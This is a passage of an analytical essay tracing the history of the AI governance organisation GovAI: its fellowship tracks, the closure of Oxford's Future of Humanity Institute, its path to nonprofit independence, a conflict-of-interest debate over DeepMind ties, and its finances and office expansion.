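GovAI now has separate titles for many of these jobs, and in summer 2026 it opened the fellowship to people who want to do them. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* still defines the work by what it excludes, as work "other than traditional research", but it also lists examples, including communications, events, fundraising, operations and research management. Fellows received £12,000 for three months in London. GovAI said that the people most in demand included operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy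 engagement professionals.

GovAI first invited applicants to work on projects of their own choice. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects instead. This is closer to Anderljung's advice that beginners should help with something a more senior person already wants done. Organisations that had submitted projects for summer 2026 included Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

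GovAI has continued the track for winter and summer 2027 and lists further organisations that have submitted projects. That suggests some demand from employers, although applications for the winter round closed in July 2026, before the first cohort had finished. GovAI has not published any results for the track. The first fellows left on 28 August 2026, so an equivalent of the 60% figure cannot be calculated for them until late August 2027.

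## From university centre to independent nonprofit

### The freeze at FHI

In the AMA, Anderljung said that FHI could extend its two-year contracts if it had the money, which he expected it to have "for the next couple of years". FHI did have the money, as Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind this grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. But according to Sandberg, FHI left a large part of the grant unspent, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

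Staying at FHI depended on more than funding. Sandberg recalls that FHI chose short contracts because the university's rules made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that the faculty froze fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says it shocked FHI. Neither gives a month. FHI accepted applications for the research posts in Anderljung's thread until 19 October, so the freeze may well have begun before FHI could appoint anyone.

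FHI may still have filled some of those positions, since Ough reports that it could sometimes negotiate an exception. Georg Arndt held one of the other jobs in Anderljung's post, chief executive of the Future of Humanity Foundation, before he became GovAI's chief of staff. GovAI doesn't say when he was chief executive, so he may not have applied in that round.

By June 2022 FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, told Ough that he had learned of the closure a few weeks earlier from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

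### The university's side and FHI's own failures

The university has said little in public. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated its statement from the time of the closure that it regularly reviews how it organises research, had decided to close FHI after such a review, and recognised the institute's contribution. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, said the university had told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and the university has not contradicted him.

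In 2023 the university had also suspended Bostrom while it investigated a 1996 email in which he had made racist remarks. He had publicly apologised for the email. That August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Most of what is known about the faculty's complaints comes from people who worked at FHI or dealt with it. The university disliked staff using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. These were minor offences, but FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who now sits on GovAI's board, wrote that "FHI constantly incurred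 heavy costs for being uncooperative".

FHI's staff also had complaints. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly responsible. He thinks it put too little effort into university politics and personal relationships to keep the faculty's support, and that it several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also outgrew its informal structure without finding a good replacement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for junior researchers, wrote when he resigned in August 2021 that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before FHI's relationship with the university.

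These admissions are fairly strong evidence, because both men admired FHI and had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The faculty's motives are much harder to judge. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, and Ough's article appeared in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic centre, which was still open when Ough wrote. This suggests the faculty could tolerate research on such questions, at least when it was done in a more conventional academic way.

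### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI left long before FHI closed. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI said that Dafoe had an opportunity to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on a dual appointment. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit.

GovAI gave two further reasons why the move suited it. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit for longtermist work on AI governance, mainly because it expected much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to try new activities. Its community had also spread well beyond Oxford, with most members working at other universities, companies and think tanks.

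Sandberg instead says that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Both accounts could be true, since the DeepMind job forced a decision and frustration with the university may have made independence more attractive than finding another director in Oxford. GovAI did not say whether it had considered that option, although Ben Garfinkel, who soon became acting director, was already a research fellow at FHI.

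GovAI's announcement is better evidence of what triggered the move than Sandberg's account, because the people involved wrote it at the time. Sandberg wrote three years later and gave the matter only part of a sentence. But GovAI had a reason to be tactful, since five of the people it hoped to involve, including Garfinkel, still needed the university's approval.

Neither account attributes GovAI's departure from Oxford to the hiring freeze. But in its report on 2021, GovAI said that leaving had given it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, both of which the faculty had frozen at FHI. So GovAI probably benefited from escaping the freeze, whether or not it left for that reason.

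### Two steps to independence

GovAI first found a fiscal sponsor instead of becoming legally independent in 2021. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that legally houses a project and handles its money and contracts. When it relaunched, GovAI named the Centre for Effective Altruism as its temporary sponsor. It kept its office in the same Oxford building as FHI, so the move mostly changed who employed people and who controlled the money.

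The sponsoring charity later changed its name to Effective Ventures. Its trustees had formal authority over GovAI, according to *Conflict of Interest*, an undated page on GovAI's website. GovAI promised to follow the recommendations of its own advisory board, but these were not binding. Garfinkel was responsible for day-to-day decisions.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) sets out the plan for the second step. GovAI expected that leaving Effective Ventures would make it easier to work internationally and to build closer relationships with partners. It completed the separation in 2024 and set up two organisations:

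- An American nonprofit with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.
- A British nonprofit company, which the American one wholly controls.

Each has its own staff, activities and board. GovAI's advisory board became the American organisation's board of directors and gained real authority. GovAI reported that Anderljung joined the British company's board, along with Toby Ord and GovAI's operations manager.

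Independence also meant more administration. GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had done, and completed its first audit in 2025. GovAI now writes on its website that it left Oxford in 2021 "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit", which leaves out the DeepMind appointment and the three years with a sponsor.

### The conflict-of-interest debate

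At first, GovAI planned for Dafoe to remain a co-leader while working at DeepMind. Ofer, a reader commenting on GovAI's announcement, objected that this seemed to create a severe conflict of interest. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation of AI could affect Alphabet's share price, so the conflict would extend to anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulating AI companies. Ofer quoted questions from GovAI's own research agenda about when the state should get involved and which legal tools it could use to control such companies.

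Anderljung agreed that GovAI had to manage such conflicts. It would continue to study regulation, he said, but most of its work so far had been foundational, and it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. GovAI had not settled its rules, but he thought it would probably adopt these:

- Anyone with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research would withdraw from the decision. His example was a ranking of how responsible different AI companies were.
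- The board would not have a majority from industry, from policy or from academia.

He also expected that most people who collaborated with GovAI would have other employers and that GovAI would not manage them closely.

Ofer welcomed the reply. But GovAI's habit of not judging companies does little to address the concern about what it might avoid doing. Recusal similarly works well for a definite decision, such as whether to publish a ranking, but doesn't help when a conflict of interest keeps people from ever proposing the ranking.

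In January 2022 Ofer retracted the claim that Alphabet is obliged to try to maximise its share price, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but stood by the main objection. The objection still seems right, because a senior employee may hesitate to support rules that would hurt the company, whether or not the company must try to maximise its share price.

After its relaunch, GovAI said that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. Ofer wanted GovAI to rule out such funding in the future as well, because even the hope of a grant could influence it. He also asked whether "private" included companies listed on the stock market. GovAI's policy later excluded donations from all "for-profit organisations", which covers listed companies, but it still applies only "currently" and does not rule out such donations in the future.

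When GovAI published its report on 2021, Ofer asked about one of the donors. GovAI removed the donor's name, explaining that the donor preferred to remain anonymous and that the grant letter had not mentioned this. It said only that the donor was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry, which readers cannot verify.

Meanwhile, Dafoe's role became smaller. By the time of the relaunch, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, advising GovAI and collaborating on research. Dafoe also joined the advisory board, later chaired it, and left when it became the formal board in 2024. GovAI thanked him and did not connect his departure with the earlier objection. In November 2026, GovAI still listed him as an affiliate, along with three other Google DeepMind employees.

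Anderljung's plan for a mixed board only partly worked. After the changes in 2024, three of the five directors were university researchers: Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. This gave academia a majority, although Ofer's concern was about industry. Ord had left the board by November 2026, leaving Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on security and emerging technology.

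The current rules are hard to establish. In May 2026 GovAI's policy page still listed Effective Ventures as its sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisers, so GovAI had apparently not updated it for about two years. Under that policy, people with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong one must also not share their opinions on it. These rules are stricter than those Anderljung outlined. The policy covers donations but does not mention fees. GovAI now offers tailored analysis to the private sector, and it would be useful to know whether companies pay for it.

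### Staff, spending and funders

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to support its work over the following years. At its 2025 rate of spending, that would last less than four months.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Share spent on staff and fellows | about 60% | about 60% |
| Share spent on facilities and equipment | about 10% | about 20% |
| Share spent on contractors, events, travel and other operations | about 30% | about 20% |
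| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |

GovAI had started 2024 with about 20 full-time staff. The totals include people in visiting positions, such as its one-year Research Scholars.

In 2025 spending almost doubled, while the number of full-time staff rose by only a third. Part of the difference is due to the fellowship, which more than doubled in size and whose costs count as staff costs. Office space explains another part. Based on the percentages, facilities and equipment cost about $0.6 million in 2024 and $2.4 million in 2025, though the second figure includes the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

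Anderljung expected that most collaborators would not be on the payroll, and at first he was right. At the relaunch, GovAI had a core team of ten, including Dafoe, and 18 affiliates. By November 2026, it listed 60 people on its team and 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. The comparison is rough, because outside co-authors do not always become affiliates and some of the 60 may work part-time. Still, GovAI has become more of an employer than he had in mind. This should make conflicts of interest among its researchers easier to manage, but far more people now depend on GovAI's donors for their salaries.

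Only about half of the 60 are researchers. Many of the others support programmes that GovAI did not have in 2021, so independence may have reduced overhead despite their number. But GovAI has had to build much of the administration that a university or a sponsor would otherwise provide. It has also changed its head of operations twice since the start of 2024.

Most of GovAI's money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Other large donors have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the Waking Up Foundation. In its report for 2025, GovAI also thanks people who gave through two donation websites, but neither that report nor the previous one includes how much each funder contributed.

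GovAI recognises that relying on so few donors is risky. In its report on 2023, it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it planned to hire one in 2025. Nobody on the team list of November 2026 has a fundraising title, although the head of community and partnerships may do some of this work. Unlike FHI, which had plenty of money but could not get permission to spend it, GovAI can hire whom it likes for as long as a handful of foundations continue to fund it.

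### London and Washington

GovAI stayed in Oxford for more than three years after leaving the university. It moved to King's Cross in central London in April 2025, hoping for a larger pool of recruits and closer contact with policymakers and other organisations. The new office had room for bigger fellowship cohorts, visitors and events. GovAI expected its larger operations team to let it add up to 30 more staff over the following years.

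The American expansion took longer. In its report on 2023, GovAI said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington and to consider a permanent team if that went well. On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office there. It said a larger role in Washington was one of its central goals because it expected the next few years to be critical for American AI policy.

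By then GovAI also had some staff in San Francisco. Its American policy research team had five people, and it hoped to expand the team to "dozens" in the coming years. GovAI did not say what this would cost or who would pay for it.
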